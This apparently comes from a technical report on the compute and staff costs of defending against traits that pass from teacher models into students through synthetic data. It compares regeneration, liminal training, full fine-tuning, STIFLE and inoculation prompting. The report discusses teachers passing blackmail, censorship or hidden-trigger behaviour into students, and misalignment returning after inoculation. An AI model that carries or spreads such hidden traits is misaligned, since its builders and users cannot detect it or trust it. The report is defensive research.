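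Beike's team has released the AM-Thinking-v1 and Qwen3-235B answers, and DeepSeek-R1's are easy to obtain. Training a student from outside the Qwen family separately on each set would show whether AM-Thinking-v1 is a better teacher in general or mainly for its own base model.

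## How much compute and work does each defense take?

None of the three defenses needs much compute for a dataset of ordinary size. Having a trusted model rewrite 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens takes between 3 and 91 GPU-hours, or a few hundred dollars at most. Training a student to check the new answers can easily cost more than the rewriting, and the engineers' time probably costs more than all the computing.

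### Writing the answers

The compute needed to generate a dataset is

GPU-hours = number of answers × tokens per answer / tokens per GPU-hour

The number and length of the answers depend on the dataset, while the tokens per GPU-hour depend on the teacher, the hardware and the software that runs the teacher. If the teacher tries each prompt several times, the number of answers includes the failed attempts.

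The most useful figures are in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026). The team, mostly at Hugging Face, built FinePhrase, an open pretraining dataset. They had a small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, rewrite web pages as math problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They compared the compute used for FinePhrase, measured in hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, with that used for three earlier synthetic datasets.

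| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 20 million |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | about 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | about 33.1 million |

Llama 3.3 70B used 24 times as much compute as SmolLM2 and wrote fewer tokens. Model size may not explain the whole difference, because the figures come from separate projects with different software. REWIRE prompted Llama to write out its planning before the final text, which takes extra time. FinePhrase ran SmolLM2 with speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the guesses that pass a check by the model. Guessing is easier when the output repeats much of a source page, so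 SmolLM2 would probably write original answers more slowly.

Generating new answers to 100,000 prompts, at 1,000 tokens each, would take about 91 GPU-hours at Llama's rate and about 3 at SmolLM2's. Rewriting 4% of the answers, the share that Conmy replaced to reduce blackmail, would take less than 4 GPU-hours at Llama's rate.

The compute required rises quickly when the trusted model does poorly on the prompts. If it needs 16 tries at each problem, the same dataset takes about 1,450 GPU-hours at Llama's rate and 48 at SmolLM2's.

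A builder who trusts a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can also generate answers much faster than the model's total size suggests. For example, NVIDIA describes a generation pipeline that runs Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token.

### Does a larger model write better data?

Niklaus and colleagues also tested whether larger rewriting models are worth the extra compute. They rewrote web pages with five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and three sizes of SmolLM2, from 135 million to 1.7 billion. For each model, they trained a student from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half ordinary web text, and averaged the student's scores over 12 benchmarks in six categories.

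The results for Gemma, which rewrote the pages as math problems, were as follows.

| Student size | 270M writer | 1B writer | 4B writer | 12B writer | 27B writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2B | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2B | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Scores stopped rising once the writer had about 1 billion parameters. The two largest students scored 0.4 and 0.2 points higher with the 12-billion-parameter writer, but these gains could be due to chance, since repeated runs elsewhere in the study had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49. Using a 12- or 27-billion-parameter writer took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time.

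On GSM8K's grade-school word problems, the 1.2-billion-parameter student's score rose with every increase in the writer's size, from 10.6 to 14.3. Anyone building a math dataset would miss this trend by looking only at the average. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma beat the 27-billion-parameter one overall mainly because its student scored 12 points higher on a single reading test.

The SmolLM2 results are weaker evidence that the benefit of a larger writer levels off. Students trained on its text scored 12.7, 14.5 and 15.9 as the writer's size increased, and the family stops at 1.7 billion parameters, so a larger version might have done better. Size also helped when a more complicated prompt asked the writer to plan like an expert before improving the page. With that prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 14.6 and the 1-billion-parameter one scored 13.7. But in eight other comparisons,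 with different prompts and source pages, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma beat the 1-billion-parameter one only twice.

Above 1 billion parameters, the teacher's model family made more difference than its size. Niklaus and colleagues compared six families, using a model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from each. SmolLM2's students averaged 16.6 and Falcon 3's averaged 15.5, while those of Granite 3.1, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 scored between 14.5 and 14.9.

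Niklaus and colleagues think SmolLM2 did well because its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks and because its output was more varied. In a sample of 10,000 math problems from each family, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same ten characters. Students trained on SmolLM2's output did better even though it got 57% of its equations right, compared with 79% for Qwen 3.

Other pretraining studies also found little benefit from using very large models to write the data, though they put the limit somewhat higher. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that models above about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training data. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports only marginal gains from increasing the model's size from 3 billion to 8 billion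 parameters.

These results may not carry over to reasoning or agent data. Even a small model can rewrite a web page, because the page supplies the facts, but a model that answers a hard question has to supply the facts and reasoning itself. In the VeruSyn experiments, for example, a student learned almost nothing about software proofs from o4-mini's logs. The generation rates should carry over better than the scores, since a chip does much the same work for each token whatever the text is about.

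### Checking the new answers

Fine-tuning one test student can take more compute than regenerating the whole dataset. Raoof and colleagues report that each fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 agent trajectories took 160 GPU-hours. The trajectories in one sample they measured averaged about 10,000 tokens, so 10,000 of them would total about 100 million tokens, the same as the example dataset. One such fine-tuning would take nearly twice as much compute as generating the answers at Llama's rate, and more than 50 times as much as at SmolLM2's.

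The comparison is rough. Raoof and colleagues made seven passes over the data, and a builder who made two would need only about 46 GPU-hours. But their appendix lists 96 chips running for about four hours, which implies 384 GPU-hours instead of 160. They also used GH200 chips, a relative of the H100, and long trajectories take more compute per token than short answers. Depending on which figures apply, a test fine-tuning run takes between half and four times as much compute as regeneration at Llama's rate. It takes far more than regeneration at SmolLM2's rate in every case.

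Training a single test student can reveal a large drop in ability, but not a drop of a point or two. To measure a drop that small, a builder might train three students on the original answers and three on the new ones, which takes 960 GPU-hours. Comparing five candidate teachers with one student each takes 800 GPU-hours.

Testing a student for traits takes much less compute than training it. An audit of 300 trials with 1,000-token answers takes about a quarter of a GPU-hour, even at Llama's rate. Agent benchmarks take longer. Raoof and colleagues ran each student three times on 289 tasks, for 867 attempts per student, each in its own isolated computing environment.

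A builder can reduce the compute to about 16 GPU-hours by fine-tuning on a sample of 10,000 of the 100,000 answers. That sample may be enough to catch a large loss of ability, but a student is less likely to pick up a weak trait from fewer examples. A student trained on the sample could therefore show no sign of a trait that the full dataset would pass on.

### What each defense would cost in dollars

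AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI. A $30,000 chip that is busy 70% of the time for four years costs about $1.20 per hour of use, before electricity, networking and the owner's profit. Rental prices vary with the supplier and the contract, so the table below assumes $3 per GPU-hour. The dollar figures double if a builder pays $6.

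The table covers the example of 100,000 answers and starts from an existing undefended version of the dataset. Each fine-tuning run on the full dataset takes 160 GPU-hours. For regeneration and random mixing, the low end of each range uses SmolLM2's rate and the high end uses Llama's.

| Defense | Writing answers (GPU-hours) | Fine-tuning (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
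|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model rewrites every answer | 3–91 | 160 | 163–251 | $490–750 |
| Trusted model rewrites 4% | under 4 | 160 | 160–164 | $480–490 |
| Random mix of four teachers | 3–91 | 160 | 163–251 | $490–750 |
| Consensus distillation, four sources | 50–63 | 320 | 370–383 | $1,110–1,150 |
| Cross-family student | 0 | 160 | 160 | $480 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the cost in every row. A builder who skips the test student can regenerate the whole dataset for $9 to $270. A fine-tuner who only switches to another model family pays nothing extra, because they would have trained one student anyway. The 160 GPU-hours in that row also include training the original student, to measure how much performance the fine-tuner loses by switching.

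The consensus row is the least certain. It assumes four existing sources of 25,000 answers each, so training the four teachers takes the same total compute as fine-tuning once on the full dataset. Based on SmolLM2's and Llama's rates, an 8-billion-parameter model writes very roughly 8 million tokens per GPU-hour, and the method needs four or five such models for each token. If the builder also has every teacher draft continuations to match different wordings, writing the answers could take 25 times as long, or about 1,250 GPU-hours. The total would then be at least $4,700.

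For a dataset that doesn't exist yet, using a weaker trusted teacher can save money. The builder has to pay to run some model to write the answers anyway, and a small model costs less to run.

Builders who don't run their own models pay by the token or by the job. Doubleword's *Generate 10,000 High-Fidelity Training Samples for $3.21* advertises a service for large batches of synthetic data. At that price, 100,000 samples would cost about $32, within the $9 to $270 range for regeneration. The advertised example is weak evidence of what another builder would pay, because the price depends on the model and the length of the answers. Doubleword also says that 10,000 samples cost hundreds of dollars from services that answer immediately, but it has an interest in making those services look expensive.

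Generation is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. With even a 10-fold fall, answers that cost $270 today would cost $27 in a year. The paper also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

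A builder who wants a trusted teacher may not get the full benefit of falling prices. Part of the saving comes from new small models that match older, larger ones, but a builder has to audit a new model before switching to it. A builder who keeps a teacher that has already passed an audit saves only through cheaper chips and better software. Fine-tuning the same test student still takes about as many GPU-hours as before, so checking is likely to become a larger share of the total.

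### The human work

A builder who regenerates a dataset with a different teacher can keep the prompts, and finding good prompts is one of the hardest parts of making a dataset. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 ways of producing tasks and trained a student on each. At 160 GPU-hours per student, that comes to 15,200 GPU-hours, slightly more than it took to generate all of FinePhrase. The search was worthwhile, since the students' average scores ranged from 2.0 to 18.8.

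The instructions that go with the prompts may still need work. When Niklaus and colleagues kept the same Gemma model and changed only the rewriting instructions, the students' scores ranged from 11.8 to 15.3, a much wider range than when they changed Gemma's size. The best instructions also depended on the model family, with Gemma doing best when asked for math problems and SmolLM2 when asked for tutorials.

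Filters also take work, because each teacher makes different mistakes. For example, a rule that removes trajectories with fewer than five turns will remove more from a teacher that works in few steps. NVIDIA's pipeline, which produced 500,000 news headlines, repeatedly generates a batch, removes malformed outputs, compares the rest with everything already in the collection to remove duplicates, picks new examples to show the model, and adjusts how often each category appears. Software does most of this, but someone has to write the rules and read enough of the output to see whether they work.

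The builder also has to verify the new answers. For math and code, a program can compare answers with known results or run tests, if someone has adapted it to the new teacher's format. Chat and advice rarely have a single correct answer, so the builder must read samples or have another model judge them. That model's preferences determine which answers stay, so the builder may need to trust it too, even though it writes none of the training text.

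Checking licences takes less time, but a licence can stop a project. Some developers restrict or attach conditions to the use of their models' answers for training other models. A builder who mixes four teachers has four sets of terms to read, instead of the one set for a single trusted teacher. Applying consensus distillation to existing datasets also requires checking each dataset's terms.

Few builders will get all of this right the first time, so they need ablations, which are experiments that change one thing and train a new student to see the effect. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in their experiments, about twice as many as the finished FinePhrase contains. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and used over 100,000 GPU-hours. Replacing one teacher in a finished dataset should take far fewer experiments, since most other choices can stay the same.

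Large projects need engineering as well. DatologyAI rebuilt its generation system because the first one was rigid, slow to change and bad at tracking experiments. A builder with 100,000 answers can avoid most of that work by running existing software on one machine. Consensus distillation is harder to set up because generation software does not normally let several models choose each token together.

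Once the new dataset is public, the builder has to maintain two versions. If someone reports a harmful prompt or a wrong reference answer, the builder has to fix it in both and rerun the checks. Deleting the old version would avoid this, but other researchers may need it to reproduce earlier results.

Papers on open datasets rarely report staff hours. The FinePhrase paper has 12 authors and the paper by Raoof and colleagues has 50, but these numbers don't show how long anyone worked or how much of that time they spent on the teachers. A reasonable guess is that a builder with a working pipeline and automatic checks could replace a teacher in a few days. Mixing several teachers might take a week or two, and consensus distillation several weeks.

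Even a few days of an engineer's time would cost more than the computing. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $4,000. The same money would buy about 1,330 GPU-hours at $3 each, enough to rewrite the example dataset nearly 15 times at Llama's rate.

The defenses also differ in who does the work. A builder who regenerates a dataset does it once for everyone who downloads it. With a cross-family student, every fine-tuner has to test a new base model and adapt their prompts and software to it. If 50 fine-tuners each work a 40-hour week on this, it takes 2,000 hours in total, compared with 40 hours for a builder who replaces the teacher in a week.

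## Can changes to the training run stop the traits at lower cost?

A fine-tuner can leave the dataset alone and change how the student trains on it. This has kept small models from picking up most of a teacher's animal preferences, while lowering math scores by about a point on average. Almost nobody has tried it on the traits that should worry users of open datasets, such as blackmail and censorship, so it may not work on them. It also isn't clearly less work than replacing the teacher, since every fine-tuner has to do it again.

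### Penalizing drift from the base model

The most thoroughly tested method is liminal training, which Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. It penalizes the student for moving away from its base model. The penalty is heaviest at the start of training because an earlier paper, *Liminal Training*, found that two small Qwen students picked up the trait in a sudden jump within the first 10 to 20 steps.

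For each batch of examples, the training program does three things:

1. It has the student predict every token of the teacher's answers and computes the ordinary SFT loss.
2. It runs the base model on the same text and records the base model's predictions.
3. It measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the base model's, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and adds it to the loss.

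The student therefore minimizes

loss = L_SFT + λ(t) × L_KL

L_KL = 4 × sum over answer tokens of Σ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p(v)]

p₀(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the base model and the student give to token v. The program first flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more, and the factor of 4 makes up for the smaller gradients this causes. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the base model gives two tokens 50% each and the student gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

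The weight λ depends on t, the fraction of training completed. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes over the data), with this schedule:

λ(t) = 1 for t ≤ 1/3

λ(t) = 1 − (t − 1/3) / (2/3) for t > 1/3

The penalty stays at full strength for the first epoch, falls to half strength by the end of the second, and reaches zero at the end of the third. This schedule is meant to limit changes to the student while it would be picking up the trait, then let it learn the task.

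### How much ability does the penalty cost?

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested five student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each teacher was a copy of the student's base model instructed to love a particular animal. The teacher wrote out reasoning for grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and any that mentioned the animal.

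The trait gain below is the rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the teacher's favorite animal when asked for its own. The math gain is the rise in the student's GSM8K score. Both are averages over eight animals.

| Student | Trait gain, ordinary training | Trait gain, liminal training | Math gain, ordinary training | Math gain, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
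| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.07 | 0.03 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.03 | −0.11 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | −0.14 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Average | 3.32 | 0.85 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

Liminal training lowered capability by only 0.8 points on average, and three of the five students did better in math with it. But Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points. Its datasets had only 77 to 269 examples after filtering, so it had few steps to catch up once liminal training's penalty faded. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because most of Gemma's datasets were about as small.

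Liminal training worked least well on Gemma, which accounts for about four fifths of the average trait gain under ordinary training. With a wolf-loving teacher, Gemma's probability of naming wolves rose from 3% to 57% under ordinary training and to 23% under liminal training. That is a large reduction, but a student with a 23% probability of blackmail would still be unsafe.

Liminal training worked better when the teachers wrote number sequences, reducing the average trait gain across the same five models from 3.0 points to 0.2. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of naming pandas rose from 17% to 59% with ordinary training but was 16% after liminal training.

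Applying the penalty early seems to matter. A constant penalty gave a worse trade-off between math ability and the trait, and a penalty in the last epoch alone did worse still. Stopping training early didn't prevent the trait from transferring, and rewording the prompts didn't reliably prevent it. The student lost more math ability as more of its layers were frozen.

### What the second model costs to run

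Liminal training requires the base model's predictions at every step, so each step adds a forward pass (running a model on the text without updating it). In ordinary full fine-tuning, the backward pass, which computes the updates, takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the extra pass adds roughly a third to the total. For the 160-GPU-hour fine-tuning run in the earlier cost estimates, that is about 53 GPU-hours, or $160 at $3 per GPU-hour.

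The program must also keep the base model in memory, which takes about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Yanagisawa and colleagues avoided this by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the program can recover the base model by switching off the adapter. With LoRA, the extra pass increases compute by a larger proportion, perhaps half, because the backward pass has less to calculate.

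### Is subliminal learning a side effect of LoRA?

Another, much simpler proposal is to stop using LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that traits pass through unrelated data only because researchers train student models with LoRA.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

where A and B are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the change, and r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can have. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers in its place.

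Nief and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B write 10,000 number sequences for each preference, then trained students at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. When the Qwen teacher preferred cats, the student named cats in 9.5% of its answers before training, 39% after training at rank 8, and about 1% after training at rank 256. The preference for eagles peaked at 72%, at rank 128. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

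They also found that the trait depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes each conversation. The rank-8 student named cats 39% of the time with Qwen's default system prompt but only 2.6% of the time with an empty one. A fine-tuner should therefore audit a student with both the system prompt used in training and the one they plan to deploy. Otherwise, the audit may miss a trait that another user could bring back by changing the prompt.

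The word "artifact" now looks too strong. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the trait was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. But with 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tried and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also transferred a trait by full fine-tuning, in a model of only 160 million parameters.

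Traits can therefore still pass through the shared-weights route under full fine-tuning, but only with far more data. Feng and colleagues also reported each student's results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical fine-tuner would see. When they chose the learning rate by how well the student predicted unseen sequences, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

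It is hard to say which side of the threshold a real dataset falls on. The example dataset has 100,000 answers, fewer than the 500,000 number sequences that were enough for the cat trait, but its answers are much longer. If each number sequence has perhaps 50 tokens, the 500,000 sequences contain about 25 million tokens, a quarter of the example dataset's 100 million. Feng and colleagues found that the number of different examples mattered more than the number of training steps, but they didn't vary the length of the examples.

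Full fine-tuning may be worthwhile as extra protection for a fine-tuner with a small dataset, but it needs much more memory than LoRA. With common settings, it takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, more than one 80-gigabyte chip can hold. LoRA can work with little more than the 16 gigabytes the model itself takes up. Some fine-tuners can't choose between the two, because Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is prevalent in consumer-facing fine-tuning services, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which method its service uses.

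### Some penalties make transfer worse

Feng and colleagues found that holding a student close to its base model can strengthen a hidden trait, which is their most problematic finding for liminal training. With 10,000 sequences and no penalty, a rank-128 student never named cats. When they penalized large changes in the adapter's weights, the student named cats about 80% of the time. For students trained on preference data, a stronger KL penalty toward the base model also increased transfer.

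The two sets of results may still be compatible. A student can learn one simple change while staying within a limit on its weights, and a love of cats seems to be that simple. In students at low and intermediate ranks, one or two directions in the weights carried nearly all of it. Liminal training instead penalizes changes in the student's predictions, mostly early in training. But Feng and colleagues did not test that penalty, and Yanagisawa and colleagues say they don't know why it works.

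The trait might also return during a long run on a large dataset, because the liminal penalty fades to zero. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained on at most 7,500 number sequences or 1,024 math answers. Feng and colleagues found that a preference kept growing slowly through 40 epochs on the same data, and grew much more when they added new examples.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Liminal training doesn't require the fine-tuner to know what the trait is, but it doesn't reveal the trait either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* introduces STIFLE, a method that tries to reveal the trait without requiring the fine-tuner to know it beforehand, using only the changes in the students' weights.

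The method needs several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks. The fine-tuner trains a separate copy of the base model on each and records how its weights changed. If the teacher has a trait that affects everything it writes, the trait should push all the copies in the same direction by about the same amount. A skill such as arithmetic should push some copies much more than others. STIFLE looks for the most consistent direction:

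û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average weight change, and S is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the changes vary between datasets. When the trait and the skill vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides each one's average by its variance.

Suppose three datasets push the student by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 4 and 6 along a skill direction. The average push is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so a simple average would point mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.02 and 2.67. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the estimate then points almost entirely along the trait direction.

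The fine-tuner can then subtract that direction from a student's weight change Δ:

new weights = base weights + Δ − α (Δ · û) û

Setting α between 0 and 1 removes some or all of the suspected trait. Values of roughly 5 to 8 push the weights so far along the direction that the model starts to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. The fine-tuner can then identify the trait without having to guess it first.

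The researchers tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine animals and ten tasks, including math reasoning, news summaries, and lists of colors or minerals. For each task, they estimated the direction from students trained on the other nine tasks. They report that a suitable α removed the preference in every task without harming performance where they could measure it, but they did not measure it on the code task.

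The nine extra students are affordable. At 16 GPU-hours for each sample of 10,000 answers, they take 144 GPU-hours, or about $430. Getting nine suitably different datasets from the same teacher is harder. Someone who downloads one large dataset could perhaps divide it into math, code, chat and so on, but only if a single teacher wrote it all or the builder recorded which teacher wrote what.

The most consistent direction may also reflect something harmless. In these experiments, the teacher differed from the base model only by one added instruction. A real teacher also has its own tone, formatting and level of detail, which would push every student in a consistent direction too. The paper acknowledges that the method always returns some direction and can't confirm that it is a trait.

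The paper is less convincing on traits that appear in only some of the data. It argues that a trait that transfers inconsistently is mostly harmless, because the student won't show it reliably. But a student that blackmails only in some situations is still dangerous, and in Google DeepMind's experiments a small part of the data was enough to pass on blackmail.

### Asking for the trait during training

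A fine-tuner who already knows the trait can use a much cheaper method, inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, describes adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removing it after training. In the owl experiment, the fine-tuner would put "You love owls" before each list of numbers. Because the instruction already accounts for the owl-loving teacher's numbers, training on them should change the student's own preferences less.

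Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. After normal training, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French once the instruction was removed.

They also tested datasets that make a model broadly misaligned, such as one of insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples nearly eliminated the misalignment for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. For subliminal learning, they report only "signs of life" in the main text.

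The method adds very little compute. A 40-token instruction lengthens a dataset of 1,000-token answers by about 4%. Inoculated models were not significantly worse at following general instructions. But inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning to write in capital letters, which it was supposed to learn from the same answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also identifies a case where inoculation suppressed a wanted trait.

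*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* objects that inoculation requires the fine-tuner to know the trait. That is mostly right, although the "evil assistant" prompt shows that a broad description can be enough. In a test with a hidden trigger, however, telling the model only that its training would give it "an unusual behaviour" worked much less well than describing how the trigger operated. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts are weak at bringing out some traits, which makes those traits poor candidates for inoculation. Unlike inoculation, consensus distillation doesn't require anyone to name the trait.

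A more serious problem is that the behavior may remain in the model after inoculation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that misaligned behavior could return under prompts resembling the ones used in training, even when the new prompts negated the original instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found the same weakness in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and concluded that inoculation makes a behavior less common by default without making it inaccessible. This hardly matters when the trait is a favorite animal, but when it is blackmail, the fine-tuner has to rely on nobody writing a prompt that brings it back.

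Suppressing a bad habit also doesn't necessarily teach a model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with false claims rarely learned to correct them. Anthropic reports that effective prompts may be difficult to select in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect of inoculation.

### Slanted answers are a harder case

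Most of this work concerns the shared-weights route, and the evidence on the content route is thin.

The best test of liminal training on content used French. GPT-4.1 nano solved math problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on its answers. When asked ordinary questions in English, the student answered in French 5.5% of the time before training and 75% of the time on average during normal training. Liminal training kept the rate at 5.5%, but the student scored 51.8 in math, compared with 59.1 under normal training. Removing the penalty after the first epoch worked better, raising the math score to 56.4 with only 7% of answers in French.

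This is encouraging, because the teacher and student came from different families and the trait was visible in the text. But the French in an answer is easy to separate from the math. When a teacher leaves out inconvenient facts about Tiananmen, the omission is part of the answer the student is learning to give, and it isn't obvious how a penalty on drift could remove the omission while keeping the rest of the answer.

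Full fine-tuning also gives only partial protection. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on ordinary answers from a teacher that favored Catholicism, after a filter had removed visible references to it. Students named Catholicism in about 54% of answers at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% under full fine-tuning. Some of the slant was still readable, since about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence".

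None of these experiments tried to stop the blackmail or censorship that Conmy passed between model families. The students in the main defense tests also had at most 8 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The problem extends to larger models, since Dubiński and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in their letter-counting work. Yanagisawa and colleagues wanted to test misalignment too, but couldn't reliably get it to transfer in their small models.

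Even where these methods work, each fine-tuner must pay for them, as with a cross-family student. At about $160 each, 50 fine-tuners would spend $8,000 on liminal training, far more than a builder would spend regenerating the answers. Inoculation is the exception, because a builder who knows about a trait can add the instructions as system prompts before publishing the dataset. A fine-tuner who strips them out would undo the protection, perhaps without noticing.

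## Which teachers do open datasets use today, and why?

Builders of prominent open datasets mostly pick the teacher whose students score best, choosing among models that are affordable, show their reasoning and have a permissive licence. These criteria favor Qwen. A single Qwen model wrote about 78% of the examples that taught Olmo 3 to reason. None of the builders below says it chose a teacher to avoid unwanted traits, though several of their choices provide some protection.

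### Seven datasets and their teachers

Ai2, the nonprofit research institute behind the Olmo models, publishes the models' post-training data under the name Dolci. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate datasets for the Think models, which reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models, which answer directly. Some of these datasets are for SFT and others are for DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on preference data.

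Dolci still seems to be Ai2's main post-training data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses most of it for a model with a different architecture. Ai2's newest models, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026), are base models, which haven't been post-trained.

The table also includes a small community dataset, *Solace 1.0 Omni*, which combines answers from many existing datasets.

| Dataset | Teachers | Student | Same family? | Reason for the choice | Attention to teacher-borne traits |
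|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | Best student scores | Informal censorship check on an earlier student |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | GLM 4.7 | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | No | Best student scores | None; warns about misuse |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | New models with a Qwen2 architecture | No | Good scores at low cost | None in the benchmarks used to choose it |
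| Dolci Think SFT | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | No | QwQ had written the answers being reused; no reason given for R1 | Filters for Chinese political values and other developers' names |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Several OpenAI models, some QwQ-32B | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | No | GPT-4.1 replaced older GPT models | Same filters |
| Dolci Think DPO | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | No | Few open models show their reasoning | Filters the better answers for other developers' names |
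| Solace 1.0 Omni | Many, including DeepSeek-V4 | Left to the fine-tuner | Depends on the student | Search for the names of frontier models | Labels answers by model |

Two other well-known collections use these teachers. Hugging Face's SmolTalk2, the post-training data for its SmolLM3 model, includes reasoning that Qwen3-32B generated for prompts from older datasets. NVIDIA's 2025 reasoning data for its Nemotron models came largely from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models.

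### Student scores usually decide

The OpenThoughts team first used DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher, then switched to QwQ-32B because models trained on QwQ's outputs performed better. In a 2025 talk summarized by AI Engineer, team member Ryan Marten compared a strong model that teaches badly to a brilliant researcher who lectures poorly.

OpenThoughts-Agent also chose its teacher by student scores, and GLM 4.7 narrowly came first when each benchmark had equal weight. But the comparison favored GLM, because Raoof and colleagues had already used it as the default teacher when they compared sources of tasks, so they had picked tasks on which GLM's answers trained students well. A trusted model added to a finished pipeline is likewise at a disadvantage, because the builder has already tuned the prompts and filters to another teacher.

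*Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a first-person account of work on the Olmo data, advises builders to trust experimental results over their feeling that some data looks bad. For example, removing programs that failed their tests often made reasoning students worse. This advice is good for raising scores, but a builder who followed it strictly would keep visibly slanted answers as long as no benchmark fell.

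Ai2 used 10% to 20% of its compute for evaluation while developing the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter models. A few hundred short trials for a known trait would add very little to that, so compute is unlikely to be why builders leave them out.

### Reasoning that a student can read

Builders of reasoning datasets have few teachers to choose from because many of the strongest models don't show their reasoning. For its earlier preference data, Ai2 collected answers from a varied pool of models and had another model judge them. It did not use this method for the Think models because there were too few open models with visible reasoning to make a good pool.

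To train Olmo 3, Ai2 had Qwen3 32B write the better answer to each prompt and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B write the worse one. This method, delta learning, relies on the difference between the two answers, so the better one doesn't have to exceed what the student could write. When Ai2 tried supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning alone, Olmo 3 got worse. Training on the pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7.

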